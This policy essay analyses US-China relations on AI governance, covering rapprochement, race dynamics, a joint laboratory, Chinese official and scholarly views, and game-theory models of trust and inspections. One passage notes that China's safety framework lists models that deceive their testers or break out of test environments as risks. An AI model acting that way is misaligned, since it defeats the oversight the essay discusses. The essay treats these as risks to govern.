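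*The God Test* applies the idea to all of humanity, saying that people "need to begin to form a true global community" (quoted by Bayesian Investor). Wright told Rozenshtein that he prefers "global governance" to "world government", because AI makes centralised power especially dangerous. He would keep decisions as decentralised as possible and give the world's nations a continuing say.

Most of Wright's argument is empirical, so evidence could show that he is wrong about how much monitoring AI rules require, how strongly hostile governments resist it, how much can be learned through contact, or what China's aims are. He sees little evidence that Beijing wants to impose its political system on others, and says it has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979. That record is relevant, but over that period China did not have the kind of dominance that people fear AI could give it.

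Other parts of Wright's argument are moral. He believes people should rise above tribal loyalties and see themselves as one community. He also thinks governments should respect one another's sovereignty, even when they dislike how another state treats its people. He supports this partly with the empirical claim that sanctions over human rights rarely work and often hurt the people they are supposed to help. But someone could accept that claim and still think it wrong to stay silent about repression.

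Cognitive empathy is mostly a skill. It helps negotiators, but it would also help a general plan an attack. Wright makes the moral claim that people should use it to cooperate.

Goldsmith asked who would have to change, and whether Wright had Trump and Xi in mind. Wright said society would probably have to change as well, perhaps through a grassroots movement that resisted politicians who gain from fear. This makes his programme sound almost impossible, but the empirical part of his case does not depend on such changes. Two governments could accept inspectors and encourage scientific exchange for selfish reasons.

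### How the race creates danger

Wright mainly worries that hostility will stop governments from controlling AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, and Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur now at the Asia Society, argue that racing also makes AI more dangerous.

Both object to a belief common in Washington and Silicon Valley. It holds that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other country. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that if two countries believed this, they would become more dangerous to each other as they approached AGI. Neither could be sure how close the other was, and the one that thought it was behind might attack the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC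 makes the most advanced AI chips.

Wright gives the same warning. Goldsmith doubted that the United States would use such an advantage to bring down the Chinese government, because chaos in China would be a disaster for the world economy. Wright replied that the danger comes from what the weaker country fears, whether or not the fear is justified.

Competition with China also gives companies a reason to hurry. Wright cites OpenAI, which said it would bring forward a release after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced an impressive model. According to Wright, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety showed that OpenAI then skipped some of its usual procedures. Nothing terrible happened, but OpenAI had tested the model less thoroughly than it had said it would.

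Secrecy adds to the problem. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes several kinds of competition and says that "secrecy and denial dominate" in an arms race. Triolo expects leading companies to work more closely with their governments and keep their best models to themselves, which would leave foreign governments guessing what those models can do.

The race also divides AI safety researchers. Triolo notes that Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. He thinks no set of safety rules can win worldwide acceptance without the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

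In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin told James Lindsay that the two countries are running different races. He thinks most Chinese developers want AI that is good enough to spread through the economy. He notes that, to help its own chipmakers, Beijing turned down American H200 chips, which he says are about twice as good as Huawei's. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought them, but one that expected a long contest might refuse them so that Washington could not cut off its supply later.

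If Graylin and Triolo are right that the United States and China exaggerate what AGI would give the winner, rapprochement is one remedy, but the two governments could also remain rivals and stop believing in a single decisive breakthrough. Triolo calls for an educational campaign to challenge that idea. Distrust makes officials harder to persuade, because those who suspect the worst of a rival will not want to risk assuming that the advantage is imaginary.

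To reduce secrecy, Triolo wants the whole industry to move to open models so that everyone can see what others have built. But open models are the easiest for terrorists and criminals to get, and Graylin thinks these groups are a much bigger danger than an attack by either state.

The two men agree with much of what advocates of narrow cooperation want done now. Graylin wants hotlines that both sides will answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other. He also wants the two countries to warn each other about weaknesses in their banks and power grids, and to programme the machines that synthesise proteins and viruses to reject dangerous orders. He says nearly all of those machines come from China or the United States.

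Triolo's first recommendation is a US-China mechanism for discussing AI, especially AGI. He says this will take "a major effort to stabilize the bilateral relationship", and his confidence-building measures include looser controls on chips used to run models. Loosening those controls goes beyond a confidence-building measure as defined here, since it would increase what China can do. The writer Sebastian Mallaby has gone further and proposed dropping chip controls.

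### A jointly run laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes the most demanding proposal, that the United States and China build their best AI together. Goldstein and Salib want to end the race without asking either country to give up powerful AI.

They think AI disarmament would fail because AI is too useful. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines, inventions and wealth it might have produced.

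Sharing would let both countries keep the benefits. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let the other catch up at once. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both governments to fund one laboratory that stays ahead of all others in the world. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know that it had the best AI available.

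The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and hire the best researchers from both. Each government would put its AI investment into the project. The staff would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for American laws and values and one for Chinese. The two countries would also split roughly equally the computing power used to run the models, because otherwise one could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other.

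This would preserve the balance of power because neither side could pull ahead. Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be more careful, because its staff would not worry that running a safety test might let the other country win.

The political conditions are severe. The United States would have to end most of its chip controls and share its most valuable technology with its main rival. If McGuire's estimate of China's chip output is right, an equal split would also require an enormous transfer of American chips. Trump has already rejected that kind of openness. China would have to put its best researchers into an institution it did not control.

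Credibility would also remain a problem. Researchers could take what they learned home to a secret national laboratory, so each government would need assurance that the other did not have one. Under Goldstein and Salib's approach, governments would have to look for hidden laboratories instead of hidden models, which may be easier because laboratories need so many chips. But countries that could verify the absence of secret laboratories might be able to agree to something much simpler.

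Graylin proposes a looser arrangement modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He objects mainly to the waste of having about a hundred laboratories, by his count, build nearly the same thing. He thinks existing data centres could support one very capable shared model, which companies would then adapt for their own customers.

### AI as a stag hunt

Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), use the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why two countries might race even if both would be better off cooperating. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who waits for it while the others chase rabbits goes hungry.

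The game has two stable outcomes, everyone hunting the stag or everyone chasing rabbits, because in either case no hunter gains by switching alone. So hunters who are neither greedy nor hostile can get stuck with rabbits just because each expects the others to give up on the stag. For Babic and Wong, the stag includes the gains from developing AI commercially and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one country overestimates the threat from the other.

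In a stag hunt, trust solves the problem, because an American president who was confident that China would cooperate would want to cooperate too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so a president who learned that China had stopped training powerful models would see a chance to win.

Which game the countries are playing depends on what their leaders want. Babic and Wong argue that AI is not a prize that only one side can have, because one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another's. This is true of software, but military advantage is relative. A leader who believes AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage may prefer winning alone to sharing, and then better relations would help only if they changed that preference. The game may also vary by agreement. A country gains little by ignoring a call about a runaway AI system but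 might gain a great deal by secretly breaking a pause.

In a stag hunt, each hunter needs confidence that the others will stay. That confidence may come from friendship, from watching the others or from a rule that punishes anyone who leaves, so the stag hunt does not show that only rapprochement can help. Babic and Wong call for both trust and international institutions that can settle disputes. How much confidence each country needs depends on what it would lose by cooperating alone.

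### What hostility does

These arguments contain three causal claims: that hostility blocks new agreements, that it erodes existing ones, and that it makes AI dangerous even while both sides keep them.

The United States and China agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 and on an incident channel in 2026 while they were rivals, so hostility blocks only demanding agreements, if it blocks any. The two countries have never agreed to inspections or limits on frontier AI. Wright would predict this, but so would McGuire and the R Street Institute, for different reasons.

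Goldsmith also cites the treaty banning biological weapons as a warning. He thinks it failed because the same research can serve peaceful and military purposes, companies and universities do much of it, and verification is extremely difficult. Friendlier governments would still face those problems. Wright replied that the treaty has no means of enforcement, and that the chemical weapons treaty looks more promising because it provides for sanctions. Hostility is probably only one of several obstacles, so removing it might make a strong agreement possible without making it likely.

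Hostility could make an agreement ineffective even if neither country cheated. If officials stopped meeting, they could not update rules that new models had made obsolete, and both countries might keep following an agreement that no longer protected them. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoids this problem because it is one sentence with no technical thresholds. An agreement on which models are too dangerous to release would need constant updating, so bad relations would damage it more.

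The third claim is that AI would stay dangerous even if the agreements held. A hotline could work perfectly while companies on both sides rushed out models they had barely tested. Better relations might not reduce the pressure to rush as much as Triolo and Graylin hope, because DeepSeek would compete with OpenAI for customers even if the two governments were on friendly terms.

Rapprochement would probably do more to reduce the fear of a surprise attack. It would also weaken what Wright calls the "But China" argument, that the United States cannot regulate AI because China would then win. Graylin thinks Americans could already drop that argument. He says China regulates AI more heavily than the United States or even Europe, and that its regulators have checked more than 700 models before release without slowing the industry much. If so, Washington could make its own companies more careful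 without waiting for relations to improve.

### Whether relations can improve in time

Goldsmith's main objection to Wright is that this kind of international cooperation takes decades, and "we don't have decades". Labenz has the impression that people at Anthropic expect a critical period in 2028 or 2029, when AI overtakes human intelligence. They hope to enter it with a lead of perhaps three to six months, which they could use to slow down and work on safety. On that schedule, rapprochement would have to come within two or three years.

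Wright said that this plan also requires everything to go right, since a rival might attack before the leader could use its head start. He would slow AI down to leave more time for diplomacy. This is somewhat circular, because a joint slowdown would itself need an agreement with China. Domestic regulation could provide some time, but probably much less.

How long rapprochement would take depends on which part of the relationship matters. Leaders can become friendlier quickly, as Trump and Xi did in 2026, but quick improvements are also the easiest to reverse. Organic transparency takes longer because it depends on thousands of people getting to know one another.

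Wright's best answer is that AI may speed up a rapprochement. "Shared trepidation", he writes in a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The God Test*, "can foster cooperation." He notes that a few months before his interview with Goldsmith, the two governments had no systematic dialogue on AI. Then Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and they agreed to talk about keeping such models away from non-state actors, though nobody had died. He hopes that a near miss, or at worst a modest catastrophe, would be enough to bring them closer.

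The timing is consistent with Mythos having prompted the cooperation, but 2026 was also a year of trade deals and summits, so Mythos may be only part of the explanation. Fear has so far produced a dialogue and an incident channel, as advocates of narrow cooperation would expect, but it did not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules in November.

Shared danger may not bring the two countries much closer. The New Republic's review of Wright's book says that 80 years of living with nuclear weapons have made people "neither wiser nor more cooperative". That is too sweeping, since the superpowers did sign arms control agreements, but they remained enemies while they did so. Wright gives another example. He thinks the possibility that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory should have persuaded Americans to seek more international oversight of such research, but many of them blamed China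 instead.

An AI disaster could have the same effect if people knew which country's model had caused it. Goldstein and Salib recall that Ronald Reagan once asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they could. AI is a harder case because American and Chinese companies are building it, and each government hopes to benefit from its own companies' work.

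Wright says the United States should try to improve its relationship with China even though the attempt may fail. How reasonable that is depends on what the United States would give up. More scientific exchanges would do little harm if relations soured again, but the United States could not take back advanced chips once it had sold them.

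## What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have at times openly rejected compartmentalisation, most famously on climate change. Asia Society recounts that John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, wanted the two countries to keep their climate work separate from their other disputes. When he went to Tianjin to negotiate in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that this would not work.

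### The oasis and the desert

According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship. But he said an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too, and that climate cooperation "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations".

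Wang did not deny that the two countries shared a danger, and he said that working together on climate change served both of them and benefited all of humanity. His argument therefore contradicts the case for narrow security cooperation, that a shared danger gives rivals enough reason to keep talking.

Wang's image could be a forecast that hostility will weaken cooperation even if nobody wants that, perhaps because officials lose touch with each other or because leaders lose political support for helping a rival. It could also be a demand, meaning that China will cooperate on climate if the United States behaves better on other issues. The rest of his remarks sound more like a demand. He blamed Washington for the decline in relations, said the ball was in the American court, and told the United States to respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that China had put forward.

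Other Chinese officials expressed similar views. Yang Jiechi, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, spoke to Kerry the next day and blamed American interference in China's internal affairs, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). Zhao Lijian, a ministry spokesperson, had already dismissed the idea of keeping climate separate.

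Wang's remark does not prove that cooperation must fail when relations are bad, because the government making the prediction can also end the cooperation. China's actual suspensions of talks are better evidence. But Beijing has been more flexible on AI. Stanciuc reported that it did not immediately say whether it would accept Bessent's incident alert system, which left chip controls aside. Within a week, it had agreed to an incident channel. Relations were unusually warm that week, however, so the agreement does not show that cooperation can survive bad relations.

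### Official statements on AI

Xi Jinping's main speech on AI in 2026, given in Shanghai on 17 July at the opening of the World AI Conference, stopped short of Wang's argument. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

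Xi did not name the United States, but AP's *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) treats the second sentence as a longstanding Chinese complaint and connects it with American-led restrictions on technology. Xi put both sentences under the heading of making AI secure and controllable, so he presents misuse of the idea of national security as a security problem in itself. He made this complaint alongside an offer to help keep AI under control, but he did not make the offer conditional on Washington lifting its restrictions, so his position is weaker than issue linkage.

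Beijing also takes a broad view of AI governance, and a dialogue limited to accidents and terrorism would leave out much of what Xi discussed. Just before the conference, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told AP that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

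Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster came closer to setting conditions. In a post, it called on the two sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and said any rules should bind American companies too. Taken literally, neither condition requires Washington to sell chips. But trying to separate security from competition could lead to an argument about chip export controls, which Washington defends on security grounds and Beijing regards as a way to hold China back.

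China's foreign ministry addressed the idea of a slowdown on 14 September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing frontier AI development. Amodei also backed chip export restrictions and wanted to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. He also objected to exclusive blocs and technological containment, as Khaama Press reported in *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*.

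Guo was rejecting a plan that would have slowed China more than the United States, so his reported remarks do not show whether China would join a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. State media were more hostile. Global Times called Amodei's proposal to contain China's AI an "unrealistic delusion". According to an opinion article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, a China Daily editorial alleged that leading American AI companies were calling for a slowdown to stop China's progress.

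Beijing also saw dangers in AI. At about the same time as these attacks, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a magazine run by China's internet regulator that foreigners could use AI to spread false claims about senior officials and destabilise Chinese society. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new cyber risks. Chen called for guardrails, but his list of dangers differs from Washington's. TechRadar's *New arena for strategic rivalry* reports that it includes a "development gap" risk, in which a few major players cut others off from the AI supply chain and build a monopoly of closed models.

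If being denied technology counts as a security risk, a Chinese official can raise chip controls in a safety meeting and consider them on topic. The Chinese language makes this easier. CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026) points out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security".

The same article, published on 1 October by the CCTV commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, says the Americans worry about AI destroying humanity while the Chinese worry about specific harms from its use. This exaggerates the difference. The technology analyst Poe Zhao said in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names as risks models that improve themselves, deceive the people testing them or break out of test environments. However, the framework is guidance and does not legally require Chinese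 companies to let independent evaluators watch them train a model.

After the September talks, Chinese officials and state media sounded more hopeful. Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, urged the Americans not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). He thought the new dialogue proved that AI could become an area of cooperation. Wang Yi had said in 2021 that climate cooperation would depend on the wider relationship, whereas Xie was suggesting that cooperation on AI could help the relationship.

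A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short. The delegations had mostly stated their attitudes and concerns, and had left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* then listed three subjects for the next round:

- a shared way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
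- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what to share and what happens if someone fails to report;
- placing AI governance in a broader framework of exchange between the two countries.

The last of these is about who takes part, although its wording suggests linkage. The explanation beneath it calls for China to participate fully and for more countries to be heard. The list includes no request for chips. On incidents, it goes further than the governments' published terms by proposing consequences for failing to report. A state media account can suggest such ideas without committing the government, and Beijing has not published an equivalent list.

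### Scholars who would separate the issues

Scholars don't speak for the government, although their views help shape the debate in China. Several want something close to compartmentalisation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, who has made the case most fully, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the United States and China should "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". She suggests they could compare safety tests, rehearse what they would do if an AI system failed, and clarify the terms they use. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines at the height of their rivalry.

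In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also explains why many people in China find this approach difficult. She writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, whereas China's diplomatic culture more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. From that point of view, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a country you deeply distrust may be riskier than not cooperating. Xiao believes AI weakens this reasoning because an AI system that gets out of control can do damage across borders, whatever the state of relations. She would therefore start with limited technical cooperation to reduce miscalculation rather than to create trust.

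By September 2026, Xiao was asking politicians for some help. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) says progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. This is far less than Wang Yi demanded of Kerry. Washington could meet Xiao's request by timing new chip controls better, while keeping its existing ones.

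Washington did not wait for better timing in November, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen, so a conversation between presidents did not depend on it. Timing may matter more for the regular technical exchanges Xiao has in mind, because experts need their governments' permission to speak frankly. She also criticises Beijing, which has called for substantive technical talks but has not publicly set out clear objectives. As a result, she says, the Americans have shaped much of the agenda.

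Other Chinese experts already wanted talks before the Beijing summit improved relations. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for the governments to revive their official AI dialogue, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Wang Huiyao, founder of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, stresses joint management of AI by the two countries. This would be more demanding than separation because they would have to make some decisions together.

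In *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a column for the financial news outlet Yicai, the commentator Zhang Rui (2026) offers the most detailed scheme for dividing the subjects, with red lines for competition and a separate list of areas for cooperation. He would keep strict limits on work in military AI, attacks on infrastructure and advanced chip design. The two countries would cooperate on AI safety, basic science, technical standards and energy-saving data centres, with reviews to keep sensitive uses out of joint research. This is far more scientific cooperation than Washington now allows, but Zhang does not make it conditional on an end to chip controls. He says it is unrealistic to ask either side to stop competing over chips.

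Wang Yong, who directs Peking University's Center for American Studies, would also handle sensitive and non-sensitive fields separately. But in *王勇：人工智能對話或成中美穩定新支點*, he approves of the two governments discussing AI within their trade consultations. He fears that if security officials ran the talks, they would label more and more ordinary business a threat. The R Street Institute has nearly the opposite worry, that economic officials will end up setting technical norms.

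Wang Yong also warns, as do many of these scholars, that trust will be hard to build if the United States discusses safety while trying to contain China's AI across the board. Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, expects the two countries to begin with risk control, such as reporting major incidents and working through extreme scenarios. In *從斷鏈走向智能向善 雙方為何需建立安全紅線？*, she accepts that competition will continue but says it should not involve cutting off a rival's supply chain. She thinks practical cooperation depends "to a certain extent" on whether Washington gives up zero-sum thinking.

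Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument to Wang Yi's in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, which promotes China's approach to internet governance. They argue that a zero-sum attitude, including export controls, makes countries less able and less willing to take part in AI safety governance. They present this as a forecast and do not repeat Wang's demand.

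Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets conditions on the rules for cooperation. She would limit it to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. She would have China exchange information about incidents and testing methods, but refuse to be "folded passively" into reviews designed by Washington alone. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. People in Washington who want narrow talks could accept most of this, though some of them see open models as one of the dangers.

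### Bargaining or fear of containment

Some of these statements suggest that Beijing is using safety talks to win relief from export controls. Others suggest it fears that safety rules will become another way to contain China. If Beijing mainly wants chips, talks that exclude them will stall once they require major concessions. If it fears containment, Washington could make progress by offering rules that bind both countries and give neither an advantage.

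The bargaining explanation has some support. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at a Fudan AI governance centre wrote in May that chips were the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue. But they were describing how each side might judge the other, and they speak for the government even less than a senior scholar does. They also thought cooperation in specific areas could go ahead while conditions for a comprehensive arrangement were lacking.

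Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips makes the simplest version of the bargaining explanation doubtful. Washington had reportedly approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, but none had received any chips at the time of the Fudan paper. American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. A government desperate for relief might have accepted these terms. But Beijing might also have been holding out for better terms or protecting Chinese chipmakers, so its caution does not prove that fear of containment was the reason.

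The fear of containment appears much more often in public. In late October, the Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* responded to Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who had urged the two countries to learn from Cold War arms control. It agreed that both should accept reciprocal limits, but warned that Washington could use the language of arms control to "package unilateral constraints" and make its technological lead permanent. It called for clearly defined arrangements that would apply to both countries, including incident reporting. Such fears have a basis in fact, since some American politicians and executives want to slow China down.

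Still, a government that only wanted chips would also have reason to complain about containment, because complaining puts pressure on export controls. Even if Beijing's statements are sincere, it could want relief from the controls because it fears containment. The number of complaints therefore can't show which motive is stronger. Beijing's choices when the two motives conflict would be better evidence.

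An American offer of equal obligations, without easing chip controls, would help show whether China mainly fears unfair rules or wants chips. If it fears unfair rules, it should be willing to discuss the offer. If it wants chips, it would probably delay. China's agreement to the incident channel fits the fear of containment better, but the channel involves so little commitment that a government bargaining for chips might also have agreed to it. China's response to a proposed duty to report dangerous failures within days, with penalties for not reporting, would be more revealing. The reverse offer, chips in return for safety rules that applied only to China, would also test its motives.

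The timing of China's decisions to leave and rejoin talks could also help distinguish bargaining from fear of containment. If Beijing cancelled a technical session after new chip controls and returned once Washington relaxed them, with no change in the proposed safety rules, that would suggest bargaining. If it stayed away until the Americans rewrote a one-sided rule, fear of containment would be the more likely explanation. The November summit is weak evidence because Xi had reasons to attend that were unrelated to AI, including a trade truce. Negotiating records, if published, would show which demand Chinese officials were most willing to drop.

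China's behaviour at home shows whether it cares about safety apart from the talks. If regulators made the warnings in the safety framework legally binding while American controls stayed in place, it would be hard to argue that Beijing valued safety only as something to trade. Beijing could still bargain abroad, since a government can take a danger seriously and also ask for concessions in return for cooperating on it.

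None of these tests would work well for a limit on how much computing power developers may use. The United States has far more advanced chips, so a rule holding both countries at their current levels would preserve its lead. Beijing could refuse because it wanted chips first or because it saw the limit as containment, and outsiders could not tell which.

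## How much trust each kind of agreement needs

How much trust an AI agreement needs depends on what each government would lose if the other cheated, and on what it would have to reveal so the other could check its compliance. A joint pause in AI development risks a great deal on both counts, so it needs far more trust than a hotline, which risks little on either.

### From a hotline to a pause

A hotline needs the least trust. A government could abuse it by ordering a cyberattack and then calling to say the attack was an accident, which might delay the victim's response. But the victim could still examine the evidence itself and would be slow to believe the next call. An honest caller has to admit that it lost control of an AI system and perhaps explain how, which could show a rival where its defences are weak. The published terms of September's incident channel do not yet oblige either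 government to explain anything.

An exchange of testing methods involves no promises to break, but one side could learn from the other and share little in return. Each side would reveal which dangers it looks for and where its tests have failed. Sheehan concedes that each might also reveal some knowledge of how to build a dangerous model.

Governments can easily sign a declaration on human control of weapons without disclosing anything, but relying on one would require a lot of trust. An army that secretly let software choose its targets might act faster than one that waited for people to decide, and outsiders could not see whether a person had approved a particular strike. Inspectors would have to examine the software that runs military operations to find out, and few generals would willingly show that to a rival. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoids this problem because each government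 wanted human control of those weapons anyway. The problem remains for the wider promise that Bessent described in November, because it covers weapons that both armed forces might want to automate.

Joint testing is harder to arrange because it requires giving a rival access to a model. Suppose American and Chinese evaluators test each other's newest models for the ability to design pathogens. Either country could cheat by submitting a weaker version to get a clean report for a dangerous model, or its evaluators could try to copy the model they were testing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the tests inside a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides sensitive data from each of them. But they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government,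 and that testing methods are not yet advanced enough to answer many of the questions governments would have.

A limit on training would cap the computing power that developers use to build any one model. A country that cheated could end up with a more capable model than anyone else has, though people disagree about how much of an advantage that would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country may need a very large lead to dominate another, and that a rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leading model or sabotaging the data centre that runs it. If they are right, one secret training run would give a country much less than world domination. To enforce the limit, each side would have to show the other where its advanced chips are and what it is using them for.

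A shared pause needs the most trust. If one side stops, even a small secret advance puts the other ahead, so inspectors would have to catch small violations. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) make a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Limiting a country to a hundred weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because cheating changes the balance of power more when the limit is zero. A pause would probably have to cover research as well as training, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and inspectors would then need to know what scientists were working on.

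Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the steps towards an international AI agency in much the same order. Governments' own testing institutes would run the first evaluations and develop their network, then agree on safeguards and begin monitoring compliance, and only then try out audits and inspections of data centres.

### An illustrative example

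A simple example with illustrative payoffs shows how trust, monitoring and secrecy affect one another. Nobody has measured the real payoffs. Suppose two countries each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. A country gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races while the other restrains, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. This is a stag hunt, the game Babic and Wong use to describe AI competition.

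Let p be the chance that the other country restrains. On average, restraint is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. A country that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that both restrain.

Now suppose the two countries let inspectors in, and the inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability 0.8. The restrained country can then resume work and get 2 instead of 0. If the other side cheats, restraint is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, so on average it is worth 4p + 1.6(1 − p). The threshold falls to about 29%, so a country could sensibly restrain itself even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

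But inspectors also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. If this harms the restrained country by 0.5 whatever its rival does, the threshold rises back to about 64%. If the harm is 1, the threshold reaches 100%.

| Illustrative case | Chance of the other side restraining at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| No inspections | 67% |
| Inspections catch 80% of cheating in time | 29% |
| The same inspections, with exposed secrets costing 0.5 | 64% |
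| The same inspections, with exposed secrets costing 1 | 100% |

In this example, inspections reduce the trust a country needs to restrain itself only if the loss from exposed secrets is less than about 0.53. Above that, the country would need more trust with inspectors than without them.

These results depend partly on the assumption that a country that races against a restrained rival keeps its full 3 even if inspectors catch it. If being caught cut that to 2 as well, the three thresholds with inspections would be about 18%, 41% and 64%. Exposed secrets would still make agreement harder, but they would have to be worth more before inspections did more harm than good.

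Some people think that racing alone would be better than joint restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view to criticise it. In their table, a country gets 4 for racing alone and 3 if both hold back, while the other two payoffs are the same as here. With these payoffs, no amount of trust would be enough without monitoring. Monitoring could change that by removing the gain from cheating. If inspectors caught 80% of cheating in time, and each country got 2 when they did, restraint would be the better choice for a country that saw more than a 40% chance of the other holding back, provided the inspections exposed no secrets.

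The probability p is close to what the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls trust, which is a state's belief that the other side would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. By this definition, a government can trust a rival it dislikes. It needs only enough trust for the agreement in question, and as the example shows, that amount depends on what it stands to lose.

Kydd's definition also separates trust from fear of punishment. If China kept to a training limit only because inspectors would catch it cheating, the United States could rely on the limit without trusting China in his sense. In this case, better monitoring substitutes for trust without necessarily creating it.

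Kydd uses models in which each state is unsure whether the other wants only security or wants to expand. Two states that both want only security may still end up in an arms race through mutual suspicion, but he thinks that in most arms races driven by suspicion, at least one state has good reason to be suspicious. Getting to know each other better is therefore less likely to solve the problem, since governments might learn that their suspicions were right.

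### When inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why two states rarely agree to limit arms when both could save money by doing so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can show it is complying by letting the other side monitor it. With enough monitoring, they write, "there is no need for trust", and it does not matter whether either side has hostile aims.

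In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. A deal saves both of them the costs of arming and conflict, and the monitoring state can use part of the saving to reward the other for complying. In slightly simplified notation, the state that could arm will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheating state could lose if the deal collapsed, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, k is what the attempt costs, and δ is how much the state values the next round compared with this one. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Monitoring has to be better the faster a state can build a weapon and the more the weapon is worth.

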